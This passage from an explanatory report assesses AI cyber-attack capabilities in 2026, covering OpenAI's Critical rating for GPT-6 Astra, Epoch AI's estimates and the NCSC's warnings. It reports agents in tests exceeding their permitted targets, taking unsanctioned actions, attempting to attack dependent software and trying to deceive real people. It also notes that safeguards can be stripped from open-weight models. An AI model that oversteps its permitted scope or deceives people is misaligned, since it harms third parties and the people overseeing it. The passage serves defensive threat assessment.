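Unreliability also harms defenders more than it harms many attackers. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that defenders can't simply copy attackers' use of agents, because they risk breaking the systems they protect. If an agent crashes a server, an attacker has perhaps lost one target, but a defender has damaged their own system. When both sides use equally unreliable agents, the attacker will often benefit more.

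Some unreliability is itself dangerous, because an agent that doesn't reliably keep to its instructions can do harm that no attacker planned. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its permitted target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute reported in August that agents had taken unsanctioned actions during its tests. According to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (2026), these included attempts to attack software that other programs depend on and to deceive real people.

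### Current threat estimates

The main expert estimates of 2026 measure different things. In its June review, Epoch AI estimated how far Claude Mythos Preview moved ahead of earlier models, and reached different answers for the two skills needed to attack unknown flaws. It combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits.

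The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just as some companies gained access to the model. But those companies also received up to $100 million in credits to use it, so the number could have risen because they searched more. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI still concludes that wide access to such a model would probably force organisations to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

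OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability by the most dangerous things it can do. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) defines "Critical" ability, the level above "High". A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened and critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical ability, and by the model's launch it had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

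This rating also rests on expert-led tests outside the benchmarks, which found that GPT-6 Astra could use unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened browsers and to gain extra privileges on hardened operating systems. During the test on recent flaws, it also discovered and used two that nobody had reported. The AI Security Institute thinks its Zero Energy results support the rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Those results are relevant mainly to the second definition, and only partly, because the agents began with a foothold and so did not carry out the whole attack.

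Irregular concluded more cautiously that the model couldn't break fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the rating if "hardened" covers a wide range, from a well-maintained browser to the few products that GPT-6 Astra never broke. The rating also describes the model without safeguards. The public version refuses to write exploits, even as a demonstration, so ordinary users can't use all the capabilities the rating covers.

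The NCSC's December assessment comes closest to an estimate of the threat to actual organisations. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. Help Net Security reports that he bases this on Zero Energy and the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. The simulated network may have been better protected than many real ones. But Haigh doesn't say what share of networks the models could compromise, and the agency hasn't tested them on a sample of real networks. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the warning that the results don't prove AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today".

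This goes well beyond the official view a year earlier. ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them* reports that in 2025 the NCSC thought a fully automated, end-to-end advanced attack was unlikely before 2027. Nobody has documented such an attack, so that forecast may still prove correct for real attacks, but Haigh now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

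Haigh also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to become comparable to Astra during 2027. The evidence is a finding by the AI Security Institute (AISI) that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on security tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. GPT-6 Astra came out around September 2026, so a gap of four to seven months would put an equivalent open model between January and April 2027.

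That date assumes that the gap stays the same for a model whose attack scores rose unusually fast, and nobody has shown that it does. If it does, attackers will no longer need access to a company's servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. Attackers could then make as many attempts as their own computers allow, and no provider could ban their accounts.
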